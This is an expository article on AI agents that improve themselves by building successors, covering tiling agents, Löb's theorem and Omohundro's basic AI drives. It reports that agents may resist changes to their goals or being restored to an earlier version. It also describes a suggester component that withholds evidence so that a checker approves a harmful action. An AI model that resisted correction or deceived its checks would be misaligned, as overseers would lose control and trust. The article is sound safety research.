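# Self-improvement by building a successor agent and handing over to it

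## Replacing oneself and editing oneself

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an *agent* is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions that tend to bring about some result. That result is its *goal*, and saying that an agent wants something is shorthand for saying that its choices steer toward it. An agent that runs as a computer program may be able to improve itself by rewriting that program, or by writing a better one and letting it take over. Both methods carry the risk that the resulting agent will be more capable than the original but pursue a different goal.

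Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described editing oneself as a form of replacing oneself in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. In their example, someone wants a road to a certain city to exist. That person could build a creature that also wants the road and leave the work to it, or attach stronger arms to their own body and lift the paving stones into place. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that whoever fits the arms has in effect built a new creature, with similar goals and stronger arms, and let it take the old one's place.

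The paper treats self-editing as a special case of building a successor and draws no sharp line between the two. It does so because a theory of how an agent should judge the agents it builds also covers the agent's edits to itself, while a theory of self-editing might be no help to an agent that builds a successor from scratch.

The *parent* is the agent that designs, approves or builds another agent, the *successor*, which then takes over the parent's resources or role. The *handover* is the point at which control passes from the parent to the successor. *Replacement* is improvement by way of a successor. *Gradual self-editing* is a series of small changes to a program that keeps running.

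The model that comes out of the road-builder is a sequence of agents. A2, the oldest, designs, approves and builds A1, which then does the same with A0. A program that patches itself on Monday and again on Tuesday therefore counts as three agents, and each of the first two lasts just long enough to approve its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff focus on successors that are very similar in design to their parents, because most changes an agent makes to itself should leave most of it unchanged. A design *tiles* if an agent with that design approves successors that share it, the way one floor tile fits against the next. The model also covers large redesigns, which the parent has to approve by the same rule it applies to small patches and to any other action.

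### The future self as one more object

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, at the same institute, gave a reason to take the redescription literally in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons and never has to think about himself, because he is nowhere in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else in it. Her self of next week is therefore a physical thing that her actions today will shape, like a bridge or a tool. To an agent in Emmy's position, they write, "the future self is not privileged", and they see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals unchanged.

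Replacing oneself and editing oneself feel very different to people. In a comment on *Robust Delegation* (2018), an earlier post he wrote with Demski on the same problem, Garrabrant attributed this to the practical accident that humans find it much easier to change themselves over time than to make a clone and change the clone. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, similarly refers to an agent's "future versions", a phrase that fits an edited self and a newly built machine equally well.

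In *Embedded Agency*, though, Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent that constructs another agent more directly faces the problem of *value loading*, or getting the right goal into the new agent. When the road-builder fits itself with new arms, the part of it that holds the wish for a road doesn't change, so nobody has to write the wish down. A creature made from scratch has only the goal that its maker managed to specify, and an agent may well be unable to say exactly what it wants. Both routes pose the same problem, but the builder of a new creature starts further from a solution. On either route, the successor is usually the more intelligent party, which makes it harder to judge.

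### Why an agent would keep its goal

All this assumes that the parent cares what its successor wants. The usual argument that it would care needs two ideas from economics. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome:

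$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ runs over the outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of $o$ given $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest total.

How sure a parent needs to be of its successor's goal depends heavily on what a successor with the wrong goal could do, as some invented numbers for the road show. A finished road is worth 1 and no road is worth 0. The parent, working alone, has a 50% chance of finishing. A stronger successor with the same goal has a 90% chance, and a stronger successor with a different goal has a 5% chance of building the road as a side effect. If the parent gives probability $p$ to the successor's sharing its goal, a handover is worth $0.9p + 0.05(1-p)$, which exceeds 0.5 once $p$ passes about 0.53. If a successor with the wrong goal would also do damage worth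 −10, the threshold rises to about 0.96.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect their utility functions from modification. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), summarizes his reasoning. Changing one's own software affects the entire future, so the benefits of a faster algorithm last forever, but so does the harm from a subtle shift in goals, as measured by the agent's current goals. His example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuades it or tampers with it so that it comes to enjoy burning them, its future self will work against everything its present self cares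 about, so an agent that can foresee this has reason to refuse the change.

Written out, the argument is close to a tautology. Let $\pi_U$ be the way of acting that scores best by the function $U$, and $\pi_V$ the way of acting that scores best by some other function $V$. Then, by the definition of "best",

$$EU_U(\pi_U) \geq EU_U(\pi_V).$$

An agent that judges by $U$ never gains by turning itself, or its successor, into a maximiser of $V$ with the same abilities, and it avoids a loss only when the behaviour that is best by $V$ is also best by $U$. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that makes cars in a toy universe. At a certain point the agent gains an extra action that changes its reward function while still producing as many cars as ordinary work does. The agent nevertheless declines the action whenever the new function would lead to materially different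 behaviour that no longer maximises the original function. The paper says the action creates a "successor agent", although it only changes one agent's reward function, so the paper uses the road-builder's redescription as ordinary terminology.

The inequality tacitly assumes that a utility function affects the world only through the actions it leads to. Omohundro allowed three exceptions, and in each the assumption fails because the function is also a physical object stored somewhere. An agent might have a strange utility function that refers to its own stored copy. The function might take up so much memory that deleting an unused part is worthwhile. Or the agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and let its rivals see it, so that they believe its threats, an exception Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality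 Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop a similar idea about blackmail, in which a machine becomes a poor target by rewriting itself to find giving in unbearable and showing that it has done so.

Omohundro considered these cases odd and rare, which seems right for the first two. But the third requires only other agents that can inspect the function and react to it, and a world with several capable AI systems might have such agents. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added cases of duress, in which a system that faces destruction may accept a partial change of goals as the lesser loss.

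The argument also depends on what the agent is like. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its self-modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. Many learning systems do neither. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists common designs that fall outside the result, including *model-free* agents, which learn what to do without a model of what their actions will bring about. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) raises a further doubt, since the formal result assumes a perfect maximiser with perfect knowledge of its environment. The argument therefore describes what a competent, forward-looking agent has reason to do, but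 doesn't establish that a given machine is such an agent.

Wanting to keep the goal is different from wanting to survive. If the utility function mentions only the road, the parent's own survival matters only so far as it helps with the road. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* concludes that if two AIs have the same goal, the weaker may decide that it should destroy itself and leave the goal to the stronger. Omohundro observed, however, that a system with many copies will still usually want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. This is probably the best reason to think that replacement differs from self-editing even for an agent that feels no attachment to itself. This reason depends on the parent knowing more about itself than about its successor, so it would not apply if the parent could inspect both equally well.

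### Where the two routes part in practice

Blocking one route does not block the other. Omohundro imagined a system designed to feel revulsion at changing its own code. He expected a capable system to treat the revulsion as an obstacle and build proxy agents to do the computations it cannot do itself. The two routes can still differ in four practical ways that matter for keeping a goal stable.

The most visible difference between editing oneself and building a successor is the size of the change. If an agent adds a pair of arms to itself, the check can concentrate on the arms and how they connect to the rest. If it builds an entirely new successor, the part that holds the goal is also new, as is the reasoning the successor will use to approve its own successors. Building a successor is not always the bigger change, since an agent can build a near-copy of itself or, when editing, rewrite the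 most important line of its own code.

Replacing and editing also differ in whether parent and successor exist side by side. A parent that builds a separate machine can study it before switching it on and run it on test problems while the parent still holds the resources. When a program edits itself as it runs, the program doing the inspecting is also the one being inspected. Amin notes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that programs able to inspect and modify themselves have been hard to reason about statically, that is, to establish what they will do without running them, especially in languages where the meaning of the code can change during execution. The difference is smaller for software, because a program can save a copy of itself and edit the copy.

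Coexistence also affects whether anyone can undo the change. After the handover, a backup of the parent is useful only if someone other than the successor can still put it back in charge. Omohundro's argument applies to whatever goal an agent currently has, including one it acquired by mistake. An agent that has come to love burning books now has reason to protect that goal, and it will resist being restored just as the earlier agent would have resisted the arsonist.

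The last difference is which agents the check compares. A1 can compare A0 with A1 or with A2, the first agent. If each successor must have exactly its parent's goal, the two checks are equivalent, because every agent in the chain then has the same goal. If a close match is enough, small differences can add up, so a hundred successors may each pass as a near match for their parent while the last has little in common with the first. Gradual self-editing is more exposed to this drift because it involves more steps. A check against the first agent would catch the drift, but it requires a record of the original goal that still makes sense to a much later agent, which may describe the world in different terms.

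Checks can also fail. If each handover independently has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that a hundred in a row all preserve it is about 37%. Yudkowsky gave this compounding as his reason for studying proofs. Tests on sample problems leave some chance of error every time, and those chances add up, whereas a mathematical proof is as reliable as its assumptions, which can stay the same from one step to the next. He granted that the resulting models are very far from how a realistic AI would work.

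A *formal system* consists of a precise language, a set of starting sentences (the *axioms*) and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones, all explicit enough for a computer to check. A *proof* of a sentence is a finite list of sentences that ends with it, in which each sentence is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. *Peano arithmetic* is the standard formal system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction, the principle that if a property holds for 0, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for a given number, then it holds for all of them.

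Peano arithmetic is a theory of whole numbers, but it can also express claims about what a program will do, because a fixed code turns the program's text into a number. Claims about what Peano arithmetic can prove can be encoded in the same way. A parent agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can therefore reason about a successor that does the same. But Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, limits what a consistent system of this kind can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

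## An agent that proves its successor safe

A small arithmetic task illustrates the parent's problem. Two registers, memory cells that each hold a whole number, start at 0. The goal is to make them hold two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12, which only 2 and 6 satisfy. Success earns 20 dollars, leaving the registers untouched earns nothing, and any other result costs 1,000 dollars.

With these payoffs, an agent that writes a pair of numbers with probability $p$ of being right can expect $20p - 1000(1-p)$ dollars, which is positive only when $p$ is above about 0.98. The agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe are stricter and act only on a proof. The parent, A1, could look for the numbers and write them itself, or it could build a successor, A0, and leave the registers to it. Before handing over to A0, A1 has to prove that doing so will not lead to the 1,000-dollar loss.

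### What A1 can learn from A0's design

Both agents reason in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic. For any sentence $\varphi$, the expression $\Box_0[\varphi]$ means that A0's system contains a proof of $\varphi$. This is easy to confuse with $\varphi$ itself. If $\varphi$ is "2 × 6 = 12", a statement about multiplication, then $\Box_0[\varphi]$ is the statement that there is a finite list of symbols that proves $\varphi$ in A0's system.

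A0 has a *criterion of action*, a condition that must hold before it does anything. Let $b$ be one of the actions open to A0, such as writing 2 in one register and 6 in the other. Inside a formula, $b$ stands for the sentence that A0 performs that action. Let $G$ be the sentence that the registers reach the goal, and $N$ the sentence that they stay untouched, which is the *null outcome*. Then for every $b$ in the set $\text{Acts}_0$ of A0's possible actions, the criterion is

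$$b \rightarrow \Box_0[\,b \rightarrow (N \lor G)\,].$$

A0 performs an action only if its system contains a proof that the action either changes nothing or achieves the goal. Suppose A0 considers writing 1 and 7. The sum is right, but the product, 7, is wrong, so A0 finds no proof and leaves the registers alone. A0 may write 2 and 6, because two lines of arithmetic prove that they achieve the goal. The criterion filters actions but doesn't help A0 find good ones, and an A0 that never did anything would satisfy it.

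A1 has the complete design of A0 in front of it. It can see, for example, that A0's output is wired so that nothing reaches the registers until a proof has passed a check. Let $B$ be the sentence that A1 builds A0, and suppose for simplicity that A0 acts at most once. From the design, A1 can prove

$$B \rightarrow \forall b \in \text{Acts}_0\,\big(b \rightarrow \Box_0[\,b \rightarrow (N \lor G)\,]\big) \qquad (1)$$

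which is the claim that A0, once built, will obey its criterion. A1 can also prove that if A0 takes no action at all, the registers stay at 0:

$$B \rightarrow \big((\forall b \in \text{Acts}_0\; \neg b) \rightarrow N\big). \qquad (2)$$

A1 has the same kind of criterion as A0, and building A0 is one of A1's own actions. So A1 may build A0 if it can prove

$$B \rightarrow (N \lor G). \qquad (3)$$

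The null outcome $N$ appears in all of these formulas because A1 has no guarantee that A0 will succeed. If A1 had to prove $B \rightarrow G$, it would have to show that A0's search for the numbers ends in success. On a harder problem, proving this could be as difficult as solving the problem. Allowing $N$ lets A1 approve a successor that might fail, as long as it fails harmlessly, so the handover pays either 20 dollars or nothing.

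A successor that sits idle forever therefore passes the test as easily as a very capable one, and a parent that hands over to the idle one gives up the 20 dollars it might have earned itself. The test also lets through a successor that reaches $G$ while pursuing an unwanted aim.

A1 would like to get from (1) and (2) to (3) as follows.

1. Suppose that A1 builds A0.
2. If A0 takes no action, the registers stay at 0, by (2).
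3. If A0 performs some action $b$, then A0's system contains a proof that $b$ leads to $N$ or $G$, by (1).
4. So $b$ really does lead to $N$ or $G$.
5. A0 performed $b$, so the outcome is $N$ or $G$.

A1 can justify all of this from A0's design and ordinary logic, apart from step 4. There the argument passes from the existence of a proof to the truth of what it proves. To take that step, A1 needs the sentence

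$$\Box_0[\varphi] \rightarrow \varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is $b \rightarrow (N \lor G)$. The collection of all sentences of this form, one for each $\varphi$, is the *soundness schema* of A0's system.

An example shows what could go wrong without step 4, which a person would hardly notice as a step. Suppose A0 wrote 3 and 5, which have the right sum but the wrong product. Its system would then contain a proof that writing 3 and 5 leaves the registers at 0 or fills them with 2 and 6. The same system can verify that A0 wrote 3 and 5 and that 3 × 5 is 15, so it would prove a contradiction. To rule out this loss, A1 has to show that A0's system is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. More facts about A0's wiring won't settle that, because the wiring could work perfectly and still pass on the conclusions of a faulty logic.

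### Trusting a successor without predicting it

A1 could avoid step 4 by tracing A0's program to the end. It would see that A0 writes 2 and 6, then check both numbers itself and approve. This works for the registers, but it makes A0 pointless, since A1 has done all of A0's work. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, apply the point to successors in general. A parent that could check what its successor would do in every situation would already know all the successor's actions, so the successor would not be smarter than the parent in any way.

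IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, illustrates the alternative. Its programmers ran it without knowing which moves it or Kasparov would make. If they could have predicted its every move, they could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game. According to *Vingean reflection*, an article on the website GreaterWrong, this gave them a well-justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively toward that goal.

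Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turn this into the *Vingean principle*, which requires any theory of successors to let a parent trust a successor without predicting its exact actions. They named it after Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer and mathematician who stressed how hard it is for people to foresee what a mind smarter than theirs would do. Deep Blue is a fairly mild case, because chess has fixed rules and a lost game harms nobody. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying the general would be a different problem, because it has far more freedom and is supposed to come up with strategies that nobody expected.

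In the formal model, the principle becomes a rule that A1 may refer to A0's actions only inside a quantifier, such as "for every $b$ in $\text{Acts}_0$", and never individually by name. Formula (1) fits this rule because it covers whatever A0 might write and contains neither a 2 nor a 6. If the goal were instead to write down the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, A1 would need a new definition of $G$, but formula (1) would look the same, and A1 could prove it without knowing the factors.

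Rice's theorem, which the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is a reason to doubt that A1 can prove even this much about another program. The theorem shows that no general method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs would cause the 1,000-dollar loss and others never would, so A1 has no test for this that gives the right answer for every program.

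Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reply that a builder can consider only programs it understands and doesn't have to judge arbitrary ones. Engineers can design a particular multiplier so that they can prove it multiplies correctly, even though they can't decide this for every possible circuit. Likewise, A1 needs only one acceptable design for A0 and a proof for that design.

The reply seems right, but it assumes that the builder can make a good successor from parts it understands. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which this assumption fails. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which produces designs by repeated variation and selection, to make an oscillator. The resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A parent that searched for successors this way might find an excellent program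 but have no proof of anything about it.

### An untrusted suggester and a trusted checker

The parent can use a program it doesn't understand if that program only makes suggestions for another component to check. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff split the successor into two components. The suggester, written $\Sigma$, searches for promising actions and for proofs that they are safe. The checker, written $\Delta$, is the only component that controls the registers. It checks that every line of each proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule.

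Almost all of the successor's intelligence can then be in $\Sigma$, which may be huge, opaque, or even hostile. A1 has to verify only $\Delta$ and the wiring between $\Delta$ and the registers. If $\Sigma$ proposes 3 and 5, it must also supply a proof, and that proof must include an invalid step such as "3 × 5 = 12". $\Delta$ rejects the proof and the registers stay at 0. The most harm a bad suggester can do is withhold good proofs, which leads to the null outcome, or choose among the safe actions to serve its own goals.

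The split works because ordinary logic is *monotonic*, meaning that further information never invalidates a correct proof. If $\Delta$ has checked a proof that 2 and 6 meet the goal, nothing that $\Sigma$ knows and hides could overturn it. (The guarantee is still only as good as the axioms, which is where step 4 comes back in.)

Reasoning with probabilities is not monotonic, so additional evidence can overturn a conclusion. An agent that accepts any action with an expected payoff of at least 20 dollars would take a bet that pays 50 dollars if a fair coin lands heads and 10 dollars if it lands tails, because the expected payoff is 30 dollars. If it learned that the coin had already landed tails, it would refuse the bet, which would then be worth only 10 dollars. If $\Sigma$ has seen the coin land tails, it can give $\Delta$ the terms of the bet and truthfully say that the coin is fair, but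 leave out the result. $\Delta$ then finds no mistake in the calculation and approves an action that it would have refused with all the evidence. With higher stakes, the same omission could hide a ruinous loss.

The trusted component therefore has to check the suggester's work and also decide what evidence to collect. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's fix for probabilistic agents requires the successor to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts, which would be impractical for most real agents.

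### Löb's theorem

In ordinary logic, A1 still lacks step 4 after verifying the checker. The obvious way to supply it is for A1 and A0 to use the same formal system. Soares and Fallenstein describe how one would want A1 to reason: the successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, and so the successor's is too. This requires A1's system to prove its own soundness schema.

Call the shared system $T$ and write $\Box[\varphi]$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$". The German mathematician Martin Löb proved that for any system containing Peano arithmetic and any sentence $\varphi$,

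$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box[\varphi] \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $\Box[\varphi] \rightarrow \varphi$ only for sentences $\varphi$ that it proves anyway, and so not for any that it can neither prove nor refute. This may be surprising, because the conditional means only that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true.

The proof uses three facts about provability.

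- **(a)** If $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $T$ also proves $\Box[\varphi]$. A proof is a finite object, and $T$ is strong enough to check it.
- **(b)** $T$ proves $\Box[\varphi \rightarrow \psi] \rightarrow (\Box[\varphi] \rightarrow \Box[\psi])$. Given a proof of an implication and a proof of its first half, one can join them into a proof of its second half.
- **(c)** $T$ proves $\Box[\varphi] \rightarrow \Box[\Box[\varphi]]$. This is fact (a) again, now as something that $T$ itself can prove.

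It also uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself and amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$". Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct self-referring sentences in arithmetic, using the code that assigns a number to every sentence. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box[\varphi] \rightarrow \varphi$. Then $T$ proves each of the following lines.

1. $L \leftrightarrow (\Box[L] \rightarrow \varphi)$. This is how $L$ is constructed.
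2. $\Box[L \rightarrow (\Box[L] \rightarrow \varphi)]$. $T$ proves the left-to-right half of line 1, so by (a) it proves that this half is provable.
3. $\Box[L] \rightarrow \Box[\Box[L] \rightarrow \varphi]$. This follows from line 2 by (b): if $L$ is provable, so is what $L$ implies.
4. $\Box[L] \rightarrow (\Box[\Box[L]] \rightarrow \Box[\varphi])$. This comes from line 3 by another use of (b).
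5. $\Box[L] \rightarrow \Box[\Box[L]]$. This is (c), applied to $L$.
6. $\Box[L] \rightarrow \Box[\varphi]$. Lines 4 and 5 together give this: if $L$ is provable, then so is $\varphi$.
7. $\Box[\varphi] \rightarrow \varphi$. This is the assumption.
8. $\Box[L] \rightarrow \varphi$. Lines 6 and 7 together give this.
9. $L$. Line 8 is exactly the right-hand side of line 1, so $L$ follows.
10. $\Box[L]$. $T$ has just proved $L$, so by (a) it proves that $L$ is provable.
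11. $\varphi$. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

No step of the proof depends on what $\varphi$ is about, and the first six lines hold whether $\varphi$ is true or false. The assumption is introduced only at line 7, and $\varphi$ follows in four more lines.

Let $\varphi$ be "0 = 1". Since arithmetic refutes "0 = 1", the sentence $\Box[0=1] \rightarrow 0=1$ means that $T$ never proves "0 = 1", and so that $T$ is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this sentence also proves "0 = 1". So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A1 lacked a consistency proof in the case of 3 and 5, where it needed to show that A0's system would never prove a contradiction.

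For A1, the relevant $\varphi$ is $b \rightarrow (N \lor G)$. If A1 and A0 both use $T$, A1 can take step 4 for a particular action $b$ only when $T$ proves that $b$ leads to $N$ or $G$. A1 would then have to prove for itself that each action is safe, which violates the Vingean principle. Restricting the soundness schema to sentences about A0's actions doesn't help, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence individually.

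Giving the agents a system that includes its own soundness schema as axioms would not help either. Such a system would prove every sentence, including the one stating that writing 3 and 5 achieves the goal. The proof would pass $\Delta$'s check, and $\Delta$ would release the action. The schema was meant to let A1 approve a safe successor, but it would remove A0's protection against the 1,000-dollar loss.

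Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. The objection based on Rice's theorem concerns programs that the builder doesn't understand, but here A1 understands A0 completely and still can't approve it. Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is sound, and if it is, an A0 that uses it will never write a wrong pair. A person looking at the whole arrangement can see this, but A1 can't prove it within the same system.

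Gradual self-editing faces the same obstacle. Suppose A1 wants to install a faster version of its search routine and change nothing else. After the edit it will still act on proofs in $T$, so before the edit it would have to show that proofs in $T$ are trustworthy. Keeping the edit small doesn't help, because the missing step concerns the part that the edit leaves unchanged. A1 can't even approve leaving itself switched on if it treats its future self as one more object in the world.

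Soares and Fallenstein accept that practical agents will have to reason about smarter successors under uncertainty. They still consider formal logic a good place to start, because people use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as with autopilot software, and a machine might do the same before making a dangerous change to itself. They also report that many of the same obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early attempts at a logic of probabilities. This suggests that the problem isn't just a side effect of demanding certainty, though it doesn't show that every workable form of uncertain reasoning will run into it.

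### Trust that runs out

A system can't prove its own soundness schema unless it is inconsistent, but a stronger system can prove the schema of a weaker one. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) with the soundness schema for PA added as axioms, in a form that also covers statements about a variable number. These axioms concern only proofs in PA, so the argument from Löb's theorem does not apply to them. In the same way, PA+2 is PA+1 with the soundness schema for PA+1 added, and so on.

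Now let A1 use PA+1 and A0 use PA. Step 4 is then available to A1 as an axiom:

$$\Box_{\text{PA}}[\,b \rightarrow (N \lor G)\,] \rightarrow (b \rightarrow (N \lor G)).$$

The derivation goes through. A1 proves (3) without knowing which numbers A0 will write, builds A0, and hands over.

The trouble starts when A0 wants a successor of its own. A0 uses PA, and PA can't prove its own soundness schema, so A0 can't approve another agent that uses PA. It would have to build one with a system weaker still. To give A0 a successor that uses PA, the designers would have had to start A0 on PA+1 and A1 on PA+2. In general, a chain with $n$ handovers that ends in an agent using PA has to begin with an agent using PA+$n$:

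$$\text{PA}+n \;\rightarrow\; \text{PA}+(n-1) \;\rightarrow\; \cdots \;\rightarrow\; \text{PA}+1 \;\rightarrow\; \text{PA}.$$

An agent that starts with PA+365 and patches itself once a day can approve patches for a year. After that it must refuse every change, even an obviously useful one, unless it accepts a system weaker than PA. Gradual self-editing uses up the levels above PA faster than replacement does, because a one-line patch takes one level, the same as a complete redesign.

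Starting from a stronger system makes the chain of successors longer, but never endless. Let PA+ω be the system that contains the axioms of PA+$n$ for every whole number $n$. An agent that uses PA+ω can approve a successor that uses any PA+$n$, however large $n$ is, but not one that uses PA+ω. At its first handover it therefore has to choose some finite $n$, and the countdown then continues as before. Logicians can build still stronger systems using the *ordinals*, a scale of numbers that continues past all the whole numbers to ω, ω+1 and far beyond. But every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so a chain that starts from one of these systems also ends.

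The later agents are also worse at mathematics than the earlier ones. In the hydra game, which Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris described in 1982, Hercules cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new branches after each cut, and more of them each time. He always wins in the end, in whatever order he cuts. PA proves this for hydras of any particular height, and also proves that it has such a proof for every height. But it can't prove that Hercules beats hydras of all heights, because that requires the assumption that its proofs are sound. PA+1 has that assumption as an axiom, so it can prove the general result.

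If the safety of an action depended on the general fact about hydras, A1 could take the action but A0 could not, even though A0 has more memory and a faster search. Practical engineering rarely depends on such facts, and an agent could probably lose a good deal of mathematical strength without any noticeable effect on its work. The limit on the number of handovers is a more serious defect because it stops all further improvement regardless of how good the next successor is.

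A chain of this kind doesn't tile either, because no agent in it has quite the same design as its parent. Researchers later found ways around the obstacle for some agents. For example, Soares (2014) reports in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove some basic facts about their environment.

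## Chains of successors that do not run out of trust

The countdown from PA+$n$ to PA ends because only finitely many whole numbers are below $n$. Marcello Herreshoff found a sequence of formal systems that descends forever. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* presents it alongside a construction by Benja Fallenstein in which parent and successor use the same system. Both let a chain of agents continue indefinitely, but the agents have some strange beliefs.

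### A countdown with no last number

Herreshoff's chain has no last agent, so it is easier to number it from the start. The first agent reasons in a system $T_0$, its successor in $T_1$, and so on. The construction needs a condition that a computer can check for any given number but that the agents can't prove for all numbers at once. One such condition uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let $C(n)$ be the sentence that the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, PA proves $C(0)$, $C(1)$ and every later instance, since each can be checked by decoding the number. But the claim that $C(n)$ holds for every $n$ amounts to the consistency of ZFC, which PA can't prove.

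Each system consists of PA and the soundness schema for the next system, subject to the condition:

$$T_n = \text{PA} + \{\, C(n) \rightarrow (\Box_{n+1}[\varphi] \rightarrow \varphi) \;:\; \varphi \text{ any sentence} \,\}$$

Here $\Box_{n+1}$ refers to proofs in $T_{n+1}$. The first agent proves $C(0)$ and so obtains the soundness schema for $T_1$, which a parent needs to approve a successor that uses $T_1$. That successor proves $C(1)$ and can approve one that uses $T_2$. Every system in the chain includes all of PA, so no agent uses a system weaker than PA.

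The definition looks circular, since each system refers to the next and there is no last system to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* gives a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of systems fits a definition of this kind. The systems might still be inconsistent, in which case they would prove every action safe. The argument for their consistency uses a hypothetical situation that almost certainly doesn't hold.

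1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Some number then encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Let $n$ be the smallest.
2. $C(n)$ is false, so the extra axioms of $T_n$ do nothing and $T_n$ is equivalent to PA.
3. $C$ holds for all smaller numbers. So $T_{n-1}$ is equivalent to PA+1, $T_{n-2}$ to PA+2, and $T_0$ to PA+$n$.
4. ZFC proves that all of these systems are consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, $T_0$ is consistent. Turned around, this says that if $T_0$ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
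5. Now leave ZFC and suppose that $T_0$ really is inconsistent. Its contradiction has a finite proof, which ZFC can check. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system of this kind does that.

So if ZFC is consistent, $T_0$ is too, and so are the later systems. If $T_{n+1}$ contained a contradiction, $T_n$ could prove that it did. But $T_n$ also proves that $T_{n+1}$ contains no contradiction, so $T_n$ would itself be inconsistent.

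In the situation imagined in steps 1 to 3, Herreshoff's chain is just the earlier countdown from PA+$n$. Unfortunately, the agents in the chain believe they are in that situation, because every system in the chain proves the sentence $\chi$, which says that $C(n)$ fails for some $n$. To see why, suppose PA proved that every system in the chain proves $\chi$. Then $T_n$, which contains PA, would prove that $T_{n+1}$ proves $\chi$. If $C(n)$ holds, $T_n$ can infer $\chi$ from this by its soundness axiom, and if $C(n)$ fails, $\chi$ is true anyway. So $T_n$ would prove $\chi$. PA can carry out this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves, without the supposition, that every system in the chain proves $\chi$.

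An agent in the chain therefore believes that one of its successors will reach a number where the condition fails, be left with plain PA, and be unable to approve the next agent. This belief is false if ZFC is consistent. The agent can't say which number it will be, because for any particular number it can prove that the condition holds.

Dropping the condition would make every system inconsistent, because the same argument would then work with "0 = 1" in place of $\chi$. A cleverer condition wouldn't remove the false beliefs. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if an endless series of systems extend PA and each proves the soundness of the next, the systems have only *nonstandard models*. This means that their axioms can't all be true of the ordinary whole numbers, only of structures that also contain extra "numbers"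 larger than every ordinary one. The supposed proof of a contradiction in ZFC is encoded by one of these extra numbers.

An agent could act on this mistake by building a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and writes 2 and 6 into the registers if it finds one. $T_0$ proves that the search will succeed, so the agent would believe that the registers will eventually hold the right numbers, but they would stay at 0 forever. Proofs that something will *never* happen are still reliable. If $T_0$ proved that the 1,000-dollar loss never occurs and it did occur at some step, PA could verify the loss at that step, so $T_0$ would contain a contradiction.

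### Sound systems for more modest promises

This suggests asking for less trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a version worked out with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Each system now includes only the consistency of the next one:

$$T_n = \text{PA} + \big(C(n) \rightarrow \text{Con}(T_{n+1})\big)$$

$\text{Con}(T_{n+1})$ is the statement that $T_{n+1}$ contains no contradiction. A variant of the detour through ZFC shows that all the systems are consistent. The added axioms are therefore true, so these agents have no false beliefs about arithmetic.

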